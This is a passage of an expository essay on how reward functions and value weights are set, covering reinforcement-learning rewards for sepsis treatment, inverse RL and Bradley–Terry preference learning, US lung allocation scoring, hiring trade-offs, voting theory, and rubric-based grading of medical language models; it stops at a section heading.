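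Few readers would notice this judgement in the formula, and Raghu and colleagues did not present it as a judgement. They tried several sets of constants and said they chose these to keep the step rewards from outweighing the final reward of ±15. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reused the same constants. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used −1 for each SOFA point instead of −0.125, which makes a unit of lactate worth only 1.5 SOFA points. The two exchange rates between lactate and SOFA differ by a factor of eight, so a doctor who accepted one would be unlikely to accept the other.

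The tanh also has an unintended side effect: it rewards a gradual fall in lactate more than a sudden one. Raghu and colleagues added it to cap the reward, because lactate occasionally changes a lot in one step. But if lactate falls from 4 to 1 in a single step, the reward is 1.99, whereas a fall of one unit in each of three steps gives a total of 4.57. A patient whose lactate jumped from 1 to 4 in one step and then fell back by one unit per step would produce a net reward of 2.58, despite ending up where they started. Fluids and vasopressors probably do not control lactate precisely enough for a policy to exploit this.

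There is a known way to avoid such loops. Choose any measure $\Phi$ of how well the patient is doing, and make the extra reward for each step

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

When these extra rewards are added up with the usual discounting, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel, leaving only those at the start and the end. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, the total depends only on the patient's condition at the start, which treatment cannot change. The extra rewards can then speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Xu and colleagues point out that this is useful only if the final reward already describes ideal care. They doubt that survival does, since a system could achieve it through needlessly harsh treatment, so they also penalise each treatment. They have a language model write the reward, including the weights, as code.

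Another weakness of the SOFA score as a reward is that it depends partly on the treatment. A patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets one point for circulation, while a patient on noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor, gets three or four. Withholding the drug from someone who needs it can therefore improve the score immediately.

The third common type of hand-written reward uses an early-warning score. NEWS2, which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, combines vital signs such as breathing rate, temperature and consciousness into a number from 0 to 20. In the version that Tan and colleagues tested, the penalty at each step is the score divided by 20, and the penalty at the last step is 1 if the patient died and 0 if they survived.

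This reward can rank an early death above survival. Suppose two patients both have a NEWS2 score of 10 throughout. One dies after a day and gets five steps at −0.5 and a final −1, for a total of −3.5. The other is treated for three days and survives, and gets 17 steps at −0.5 and a final 0, for a total of −8.5. A much larger penalty for death would fix this, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

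Some researchers turn one of the measures into a limit, so they don't have to decide how many SOFA points a unit of lactate is worth. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) uses the SOFA score as the reward and sets a safety threshold of 8.5 mmol/L for lactate. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and lactate levels of 2 and 8 mmol/L count the same because both are below it.

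### Two survivors

None of these rewards reflects much about a survivor's quality of life after discharge. Suppose two patients arrive with a SOFA score of 10 and a lactate of 4, and lactate falls to 1 at the same pace in both. The first patient's SOFA score falls to 2, and the patient walks home a week later. The second patient's score falls only to 8, and the patient is discharged to a nursing facility and needs dialysis for life.

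A reward based only on survival would be the same for these two patients, and Raghu and colleagues' reward also gives both +15 at the end. Ignoring the small penalty for steps without change, the better recovery adds 0.75 along the way, about as much as a fall of 0.4 in lactate would have added. This difference would disappear if the second patient's kidneys failed after the period the data cover, which is often only the first two days after diagnosis.

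A designer could add terms for outcomes such as dialysis, going home and time on a ventilator, but each would need a weight. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that changing the reward could substantially change the learned sepsis policy, as could changing the inputs, the time step or the random seed. This is a good reason to look for a way to set the weights without relying on a researcher's guess.

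### Learning the reward from what doctors do

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and works backwards to a reward that would explain it. If doctors keep reducing fluid once a patient's lungs begin to fill, the method can infer that they care about the lungs, although nobody wrote that down. Formally, it looks for a reward $r$ under which the doctors' policy does at least as well as any other policy $\pi$:

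$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{doctors}}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

Many rewards satisfy this condition. For example, a reward of zero for everything satisfies it because every policy then does equally well. The method therefore needs further assumptions to choose a reward. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) narrowed the choice by building the reward from factors that contribute to death and from indicators in treatment guidelines.

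Inverse reinforcement learning's bigger assumption is that doctors already choose nearly the best doses. The AI Clinician's designers set out to improve on doctors because they thought many doses were wrong. If doctors habitually give too much fluid, the inferred reward may favour giving fluid for its own sake. The method can also attribute a decision to a doctor's values when it came from the doctor's knowledge. For example, a doctor might withhold fluid after seeing on an ultrasound scan that the heart is failing. If the records leave out the scan, the method can only attribute the decision to a dislike of giving fluid.

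### Learning the reward from comparisons

A doctor who cannot say what a unit of lactate is worth may still be able to look at two patients' stays and say which went better. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns such judgements into numbers. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the total rewards for two stays, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

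$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}.$$

If two stays have equal total rewards, the probability that a judge prefers either one is 50%. A difference of 1 gives the stay with the higher total a probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward function to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. Each total is a sum over four-hour steps, so training on judgements about whole stays produces rewards for individual steps. Developers train many reward models for language models the same way.

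Comparisons don't require doctors to have treated anyone well, since a judge can learn as much from a bad stay as from a good one. But the model assumes that every stay has a place on one scale, so a judge who finds two outcomes on a par, in Chang's sense, can only record a tie. Making thousands of comparisons would also take up a great deal of doctors' time.

### Scores from discharge summaries

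Tan and colleagues' answer to the cost was to use judgements that doctors had already written down. When a patient leaves hospital or dies, a doctor writes a summary of what happened. The researchers took 25,370 intensive-care stays for sepsis at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and had the language model GPT-OSS-120B read each summary and score the stay:

1. The patient died suddenly or early, perhaps avoidably.
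2. The patient died after a long or inevitable decline.
3. The patient survived with a very poor outcome, such as new and lasting dialysis.
4. The patient survived and partly recovered.
5. The patient survived and recovered well.

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how informative each summary was about the treatment of sepsis. The researchers then paired stays with different scores and trained a reward function on the pairs with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. A pair counted for more if its scores were further apart and its summaries were more informative. For example, if the summaries are rated 0.9 and 0.8, a pair with scores of 5 and 1 gets a weight of (5 − 1) × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.88, and a pair with scores of 5 and 4 gets 0.72. The finished reward function uses only the patient's measurements and doses, so it can score a new patient without a summary.

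The language model scored the summaries about as well as a doctor does. Three clinicians, all co-authors, scored 150 of them, and their agreement with the model was 0.910 on a version of Cohen's kappa that treats near misses leniently, compared with 0.917 between one clinician and another. Agreement was high partly because the summaries state whether the patient died, which alone separates scores of 1 and 2 from the rest. The model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, compared with 74% for two clinicians.

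The next table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between each reward's total for a stay and the patient's outcomes. Support-free days are days in the first week when the patient was alive and not on vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. Discharge status runs from 0 for death or hospice to 7 for going home. The last two columns come from 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, where the researchers applied a version of the Boston reward without retraining it. The Amsterdam data did not include discharge status.

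| Reward | Death, Boston | Support-free days, Boston | Discharge status, Boston | Death, Amsterdam | Support-free days, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | −0.57 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.69 | 0.74 |
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.76 | 0.68 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.72 | 0.67 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | 0.41 | −0.56 | 0.60 |

The survival-only reward has the strongest correlation with death, at −0.64, as expected of a reward based on survival itself. Because only 15% of the Boston patients died, even a reward that ranked every survivor above every patient who died would reach only about −0.62 if no totals were tied. The learned reward comes close to that and follows recovery clearly better than the survival-only reward does. When the researchers shuffled the scores among patients and trained again, the correlations almost vanished, so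 the summaries contain real information.

The reward's advantage on discharge status is partly built in. The language model's input included where each patient went after hospital and whether they were on dialysis, and its instructions described going home as generally a sign of good recovery. A reward trained to reproduce the model's scores will reflect both pieces of information. Amsterdam is a better test because the reward had to work on patients whose summaries nobody had scored. Its lead on support-free days there shrank from 0.10 to 0.06.

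### Does following the policy help?

A reward that describes past patients well may still produce a bad policy. Tan and colleagues trained one policy on each reward, using the same algorithm. They could not directly compare the policies' estimated total rewards, because each reward has its own units. They could have used importance sampling to estimate each policy's death rate, but few patients' treatment would have matched any of the policies, and comparing death rates would again have made survival the only measure of success.

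Instead, they measured how far each patient's actual doses were from a policy's recommendations, and checked whether patients did worse when that distance was larger. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of how ill the patient was at the start. For the policy trained on summaries, each extra standard deviation of distance was associated with 0.84 fewer support-free days and 7.8 more hours in shock. For the survival-only policy, the figures were 0.62 days and 5.1 hours. The two policies looked almost the same on deaths.

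Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these are associations, and Gottesman and colleagues had already shown how a similar method can mislead. Gottesman's team plotted death rates against the gap between recommended and actual doses. Patients died least often when the gap was zero, which seemed to support the learned policy, but the curves were similar for policies of random doses and no treatment. Very ill patients get large doses and often die, so their gap is large under any policy that mostly recommends small doses.

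Tan and colleagues' adjustments reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a patient who was stable at first may deteriorate and need more drugs the next day. Their own check with a random policy also suggests that some of the problem remains. Patients whose doses were further from the random recommendations spent 4.2 fewer hours in shock, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Because the recommendations were random, the difference can't reflect their quality. It probably arose because patients who needed no drugs, and were therefore healthier, had doses far from those of a policy that usually recommends some.

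The same doubt applies to the claim that the policy trained on summaries achieves good results with less treatment. For each standard deviation of distance from that policy, patients received 61 ml more fluid per step, compared with 18 ml for the survival-only policy. But the policy recommends little treatment for milder cases, so patients who got a lot of treatment were bound to be far from it. Comparing it with a policy of no treatment would have helped show how much of the result comes from this. When the researchers retrained the policies in Amsterdam, the gap in support-free days between the two fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which could easily be chance.

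### Who writes the summaries

Doctors often describe their own care in discharge summaries. A doctor who feels responsible for a death may present it as inevitable, which could turn a 1 into a 2. The three clinicians could not have caught this, because they read the same summaries as the language model. If hospitals knew their summaries would train treatment systems, they would have another reason to write flattering ones, much as they have a reason to record more diagnoses when insurers pay for them.

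The instructions to the language model also contain value judgements. They rank a slow, expected death above a sudden one, although some patients would prefer to die suddenly. They treat a move to hospice as strong evidence for a 3, even if the patient wanted to stop treatment and died peacefully at home, like the lymphoma patient who declined chemotherapy. Because the weights depend on the difference in scores, the step from a sudden death to a slow one counts as much as the step from a partial recovery to a good one.

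Anyone can read these choices, so they are easier to criticise than a −0.125 in a formula. People other than doctors can also make the comparisons, as in studies that ask the public how to allocate donor organs. Designers could instead keep a hand-written reward but treat it as evidence about the true one. A randomised trial could establish how two sepsis policies affect patients, which past records cannot. But if one policy saved slightly more lives and the other sent more survivors home without dialysis, the trial would not determine which one to use, and patients and their families might disagree with doctors about the choice.

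## Combining the values of several stakeholders

A system can recommend only one dose of a sepsis treatment at a time, so patients, families and doctors who disagree about treatment still need a single policy. Transplant services have faced this kind of problem for decades. A donated lung can go to only one patient, so somebody has to decide in advance how much each consideration counts.

### Four ways to choose a patient

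Suppose one lung is available and four patients could use it. Doctors have scored each patient from 0 to 1 on urgency (how soon they would die without it) and on expected benefit (how long they would live with it).

| Patient | Urgency | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Carl | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Dora | 0.45 | 0.60 |

A weighted sum gives urgency a weight $w$ and benefit the remaining $1-w$. Ana's total is $0.9w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.5w$, and Ben's is $0.5w + 0.7(1-w) = 0.7 - 0.2w$. The two are equal when $w = 3/7$, or about 0.43. Ana gets the lung if $w$ is higher than this, and Ben gets it if $w$ is lower. A committee that lowered the weight slightly, from 0.45 to 0.40, would therefore change which patient lives.

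A hard constraint rules out every option that fails some minimum. If the hospital refuses anyone with an expected benefit below 0.5 and then chooses the most urgent patient left, the lung goes to Carl. He would lose it if his expected benefit fell to 0.49. Under a strict priority order, the second consideration matters only when options tie on the first. If urgency comes first, Ana gets the lung, and she still would if her expected benefit were 0.01.

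The fourth method removes an option only if another is better on at least one count and no worse on the rest. Ben beats Dora on both counts, so Dora drops out. The remaining three form the Pareto frontier, and a person chooses among them. Carl is on the frontier, but no value of $w$ puts him first in a weighted sum, because either Ana or Ben always has a higher total. Weighted sums can exclude a compromise this way even if most people would have picked it.

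The best argument for weighted sums is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that the preferences of every stakeholder and of the group satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and it doesn't apply to people who cannot rank some of their options.

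Constraints can also stop stakeholders from leaving. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, so every region could gain. But a rule that treats all patients equally may take so many organs from regions with many donors that those regions would do better alone. Okada's procedure searches for the best allocation in which each region does about as well as it would by itself.

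### Asking the public about kidneys

In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with each other. Software searches for the best set of trades, and a committee usually sets the software's priorities. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried getting those priorities from the public.

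The researchers first asked 100 people online which attributes of a patient a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age came up most, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the question had used age as an example. Health habits such as drinking had 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 in favour and 9 against. The researchers dropped all less popular attributes, including whether a patient had dependents.

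Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 pairs and chose who in each pair should get a kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the sepsis researchers also used. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness scored 1.00, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

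These scores describe how often people chose each patient. Scores of 1.00 and 0.24 mean that about 81% of people would choose the first patient, not that they think that patient's life is four times as valuable. In addition, nobody had asked the participants whether two young patients should come before three old ones. Freedman and colleagues therefore used a strict priority order. The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose between sets of trades that achieve that number.

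In simulations of five years of trading, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But when the scores were used, patients with the highest-scoring profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order barely changed the results.

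The order therefore matters a great deal, and it depended partly on the statistical method used to score the profiles. The simulations used a separate score for each whole profile. When the researchers instead built the scores from the three attributes, a young heavy drinker without cancer moved ahead of a young light drinker with cancer. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and surgeons.

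### A points score for lungs

American hospitals have allocated lungs by a weighted sum since 9 March 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national allocation rules, previously sorted patients into classes with sharp boundaries, such as a circle around the donor's hospital. OPTN (2020) called the replacement continuous distribution, because it combines all of a patient's characteristics into a single score. The weights below come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

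| Attribute | Weight until May 2026 | Weight since |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival in the next year without a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match harder | 15% | 14.17% |
| Being under 18 | 20% | 18.89% |
| Having once donated an organ | 5% | 4.72% |
| Closeness to the donor's hospital | 10% | 15% |

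OPTN consulted widely on the original weights. In August 2020 it asked members of the transplant community to prioritise the attributes. Analysts also inferred the old rules' implicit weights from the rankings they had produced, and found that closeness had counted for most. According to Valapour, several rounds of such analysis led to the 15% for biology, but the lung committee still wanted further work. A public comment period followed, and Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, briefed the board on the weights and the public's reaction.

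Equal weights do not give two attributes equal influence, because each also has a formula that turns a patient's condition into points. If $d$ is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, the original formula for urgency was

$$25 \times \frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}.$$

A patient expected to live only half a year without a transplant gets 4.2 of the 25 points, because the formula gives most of them to people close to death. Points for survival after a transplant rise by 5 for each expected year. One more expected year after a transplant therefore counts for more than the difference between being expected to survive the whole coming year without one and being expected to survive half of it.

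Early results were encouraging. According to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants Following Implementation of Lung Continuous Distribution*, about a third of transplants went to the most urgent group. In *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), who chaired OPTN's lung committee, report higher transplant rates and better access for women and short patients. Patients with blood type O still had trouble getting lungs, even though OPTN had changed the blood-type points in September 2023 to help them. These results compare different periods, so other changes in transplant care may explain part of the improvement.

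In 2024, staff allocated about 15% of lungs out of the ranked order. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked the increase in out-of-order allocation to the new score, which brings more distant hospitals onto the list. One committee member calculated that working through the first 20 candidates could take at least 11 hours, given the time each hospital has to reply.

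OPTN's board asked the lung committee for changes that would make the ranking easier to follow. The committee looked at simulations that gave more weight to closeness, and twelve members voted to change nothing for now (OPTN, 2025, minutes). They wanted more data, partly because out-of-order allocation was already falling. When asked for a fallback, nine members chose a weight of 15% with a steeper penalty for distance, and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2. In the simulations, deaths on the waiting list rose when the weight exceeded 15%, and short patients remained particularly at risk (OPTN, 2025, board meeting summary).

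The increase in weight from 10% to 15% understates the change. Under the old formulas, a patient 50 nautical miles from the donor had a 1.9-point advantage over one 700 miles away. The higher weight alone would have raised that to 2.9 points, but with the new distance curve it is 6.5. Most of the increase therefore came from the curve, which anyone debating only the weights would have missed.

OPTN had planned similar scores for other organs, but HRSA paused that work. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, told OPTN that before resuming, it would need a plan to fix out-of-order allocation of lungs and a plan to monitor the next organ, possibly hearts. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) gave no date for lifting the pause. In August 2026, OPTN's board was still preparing a policy on organ offers, one part of the fix, for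 public comment (OPTN, 2026, board agenda). So lungs appear to be the only organ that the United States allocates this way in late 2026.

### Performance and diversity in hiring

Employers often combine several selection methods, and the weight they give each one affects both how well new employees perform and who gets hired. *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2007) shows how to compute the Pareto frontier between selection quality and adverse impact.

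Suppose the call centre uses a structured interview and a reasoning test, which correlate 0.42 and 0.31 with performance and 0.2 with each other. Applicants from a minority group score 0.23 standard deviations lower on average in the interview and 0.79 lower on the test. The table shows the results if the centre accepts 10% of majority applicants and applies the same cutoff to everyone.

| Weight on the interview | Correlation with performance | Minority applicants accepted |
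|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | 2.6% |
| 61% | 0.48 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 0.46 | 4.7% |
| 100% | 0.42 | 6.5% |

Equal weights are a mistake however much the managers value performance or diversity, because a weight of 61% gives more of both. From 61% up to 100%, each gain in diversity loses some performance. Moving from 61% to 80% gives up about 4% of the benefit of selection and raises the minority acceptance rate by nearly half. The managers can use the calculation to see the size of the loss, but they have to decide whether to accept it. The calculation also treats the performance ratings as correct, so it would overstate the loss if supervisors underrated minority employees. Song, Wee and Newman found in *Diversity Shrinkage* (2017) that the best weights in one group of applicants may do less well in the next.

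A hard constraint is the main alternative. Xu and Zhang's *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* describes systems that maximise predicted performance while keeping the minority acceptance rate above some fraction of the majority rate. American law bars these systems from using an applicant's race or sex, so they may favour majority applicants whose data resembles the minority group's.

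Xu and Zhang attribute some of the trouble to confusing the choice of whom to hire with the choice of whom to interview. Suppose one applicant would certainly perform at 6 out of 10, and another has an even chance of performing at 10 or 1. The first is the better hire, with an average of 6 against 5.5. But suppose an interview would reveal how well an applicant would perform, and the employer could otherwise hire someone who performs at 5. Interviewing the second applicant is then worth 7.5 on average, while interviewing the first is worth only 6. A system built to make final choices rejects such risky applicants. Xu and Zhang show that using such a system for screening can lower the quality of the eventual hires and treat people within the minority group unfairly.

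Constraints can also hurt the groups they are meant to protect. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, illustrate this with diabetes screening, which they assume benefits anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. In American survey data, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients had a risk above that. A rule that screened 85% of each group would miss many Asian patients with risks of up to about 2.5%, and would needlessly screen white patients with risks as low as 1%. Hiding race from the model also does harm, because nearly 14% of Asian patients would then miss a helpful screening and about 9% of white patients would be screened needlessly.

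This argument is strong for diabetes screening, because a clinic can screen everyone who would benefit. The call centre has only 40 jobs, so requiring equal acceptance rates would move jobs from one group to another rather than leave both with fewer. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treat scarcity separately, with a simulated budget for free rides to court. The budget could prevent at most 730 missed court dates, by giving about 30% of rides to Black residents, who lived further from the court. An equal split would prevent 710. When they showed 144 Americans a range of such options, the most common choice was the equal split, and only 19% chose the option that prevented the most missed dates.

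### Letting stakeholders vote

Freedman and colleagues combined everyone's answers into one set of weights. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up, instead samples new weights each time from the range of views people expressed, so minority opinions sometimes determine the outcome. Another approach is to build a separate model for each stakeholder and combine the models' choices by vote.

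Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) combined stakeholders' values in *WeBuildAI*, working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model for choosing which organisation should receive a donation. They could compare pairs of imaginary recipients, from which software inferred their priorities, or write a scoring rule, and then keep whichever model represented them better. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. The Borda count then gives a recipient more points the higher each model ranks it, and staff see the recipients with the most points.

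Participants generally felt that their models represented them, and building the models made staff notice inconsistencies in their past decisions. Tests on past donations suggested that the system would spread food more fairly without making journeys longer. But a poor choice in food donation usually does far less harm than one in medicine. The participants also had a continuing relationship with the charity, whereas most applicants to a call centre apply once and would be voting on their own chances.

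Voting has limits that better software cannot remove. Suppose three models rank a shelter first, a school second and a church third, while two rank the school first, the church second and the shelter third. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, the school beats the shelter by 7 points to 6. If the church withdraws, the shelter beats the school by three votes to two, although every model still ranks the shelter and the school in the same order as before.

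Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it gives no single person control. Gibbard and Satterthwaite later proved that if a method can pick any of three or more winners and gives no single person control, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids Arrow's result by using how strongly people prefer things, but someone then has to compare that strength between people.

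People's answers are also less stable than they appear in a single survey. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about who should get a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. If the changes were random, averaging over hundreds of people would cancel much of their effect. They matter more for a model of one person, and for any pair of patients ranked almost equally. Some changes may also occur because the choice has no right ranking, which a forced answer would hide.

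Surveying more people cannot settle whose answers should count. Freedman and colleagues used a website for paid online tasks to recruit people who may never have met anyone on dialysis. Patients know more about the illness, but each has a stake in the result. Surgeons know the prognosis, but as Freedman and colleagues point out, medical training doesn't obviously help anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. In *WeBuildAI*, the participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the charity's staff the largest share.

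### Consultation as decoration

Organisations can also consult people without letting them change anything. Sloane, Moss and colleagues call this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). One way to detect it is to check whether people's answers could still have changed the decision when the organisation consulted them.

The lung score gives mixed evidence. A patient representative on the committee asked for a period of monitoring before any permanent change, and the committee voted for this, but the board changed the weights anyway. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patients' group, complained that the board had decided without clear public communication or patient engagement. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, before public comment closed on 3 July. The comments could still matter, because the emergency measure expires after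 twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces it.

Counting comments is a poor way to measure opinion. Nearly 350 people objected through a template on the Lung Transplant Foundation's website before the deadline. The group could organise its supporters, who had good reason to care, but their comments don't show what most patients on the waiting list thought. Patients who might gain from shorter journeys had no similar campaign.

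### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that combining preferences is the wrong aim, because preferences leave out much of what people value, people often form them on the spot, and adding them up ignores the reasons behind them. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that everyone with a stake in that role could agree to.

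People already judge doctors by standards that a patient and an insurer can both accept, even though they may want different treatments. A doctor should explain the options, respect a refusal and not take payments from a drug company for prescribing its products. For a hiring system, the standards might include judging applicants only on what the job requires and giving reasons for a rejection. Rejected applicants could accept those standards even though they wanted the job. One advantage over adding up preferences is that a recruiter's standards exclude a preference for hiring one's own relatives, which would count in the sum.

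One reply is that agreed standards do not settle the hardest disagreements. American transplant rules already require OPTN to improve access, avoid futile transplants and place organs efficiently. Few people object to these aims, yet the aims do not determine whether closeness to the donor hospital should count for 10% or 15%. Such standards work well as constraints, but somebody still has to set the weights within them.

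Standards also tend to reflect the people who wrote them. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of doctors said they generally did not tell patients with cancer their diagnosis. The profession regarded this as good practice, though many patients would have disagreed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that such a standard fails their test, since patients never agreed to it. But finding out what patients would agree to requires a procedure for hearing them and settling their disagreements. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue for using voting theory to design such procedures.

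## Rubrics and written standards for language models

A developer can give a language model written standards such as "explain the options and respect a refusal", but a grader must turn them into a score for training or testing. Graders usually do this with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth some points. The grader, in this case a second model, checks an answer against each criterion and adds up the points.

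### Scoring an answer

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks what to do. A physician might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a doctor should see the baby today | +7 |
| Explains how to take the temperature accurately | +3 |
| Suggests giving ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at this age | −5 |

Let $w_i$ be the points for criterion $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the standard formula, which divides the points an answer earns by the most it could have earned:

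$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

An answer that sends the baby to a doctor today but suggests ibuprofen in the meantime scores (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2. Without the ibuprofen, it would score 0.7. An answer that only explains how to use a thermometer would score 0.3, more than the first answer. A physician who thinks the first answer should score higher has to change the points, which are value judgements, like the weights in the lung score.

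### HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on it. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, following instructions and awareness of the user's situation.

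The grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for it. Macro F1 averages the grader's scores on criteria that physicians marked as met and on those they marked as not met, with 1 being perfect agreement. Plain agreement would be misleading because 77% of the physicians' marks were "met", so a grader that marked everything as met would agree with 77% of them, though its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

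Physicians who checked the same answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences in strictness explain little of this, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases should therefore help a little, but Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of the disagreement. A better grader can't remove it either, because in these cases physicians don't agree on a verdict for it to match.

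Later tests extend the method to other users and countries. HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, covers consultations, documentation and medical research (Becker's, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). In China, *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared its grader with two groups of physicians and found macro F1 scores of 0.779 and 0.738. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) pools 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies so that developers can test the graders.

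Using a rubric in another country requires adapting it as well as translating it. Hisada and colleagues had physicians adapt 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, then graded 18 models with both the adapted rubrics and a machine translation. The two versions ranked the models similarly, but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked the same criteria again. In one case, only swapping in the name of a Japanese cough syrup would have penalised an accurate statement about its ingredients. Such errors may hardly affect model rankings, where many of them cancel out, but they matter more in training, which pushes a model towards whatever earns marks on each question.

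### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model on medical questions with several kinds of reward. In every version in the table below, a judge model gave each answer a single overall rating, but the versions differed in what the judge could read beforehand. The reference answers came from experts or stronger models. The researchers then tested each trained model on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training.

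| What the judge had besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. Much of a rubric's value therefore probably comes from giving the judge a description of what a good answer to the particular question contains. Two other results fit this explanation. Rubrics improved the judgement of small judge models most, and a fixed list of general criteria worked less well than criteria written for each question. The comparison favours rubrics somewhat, because HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics.

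Unlike a single rating such as 2 out of 10, a rubric also lets people see where an answer lost marks. A doctor who sees a score of 0.2 for the answer about the feverish baby can trace it to the ibuprofen at once and can also object to the five-point penalty.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

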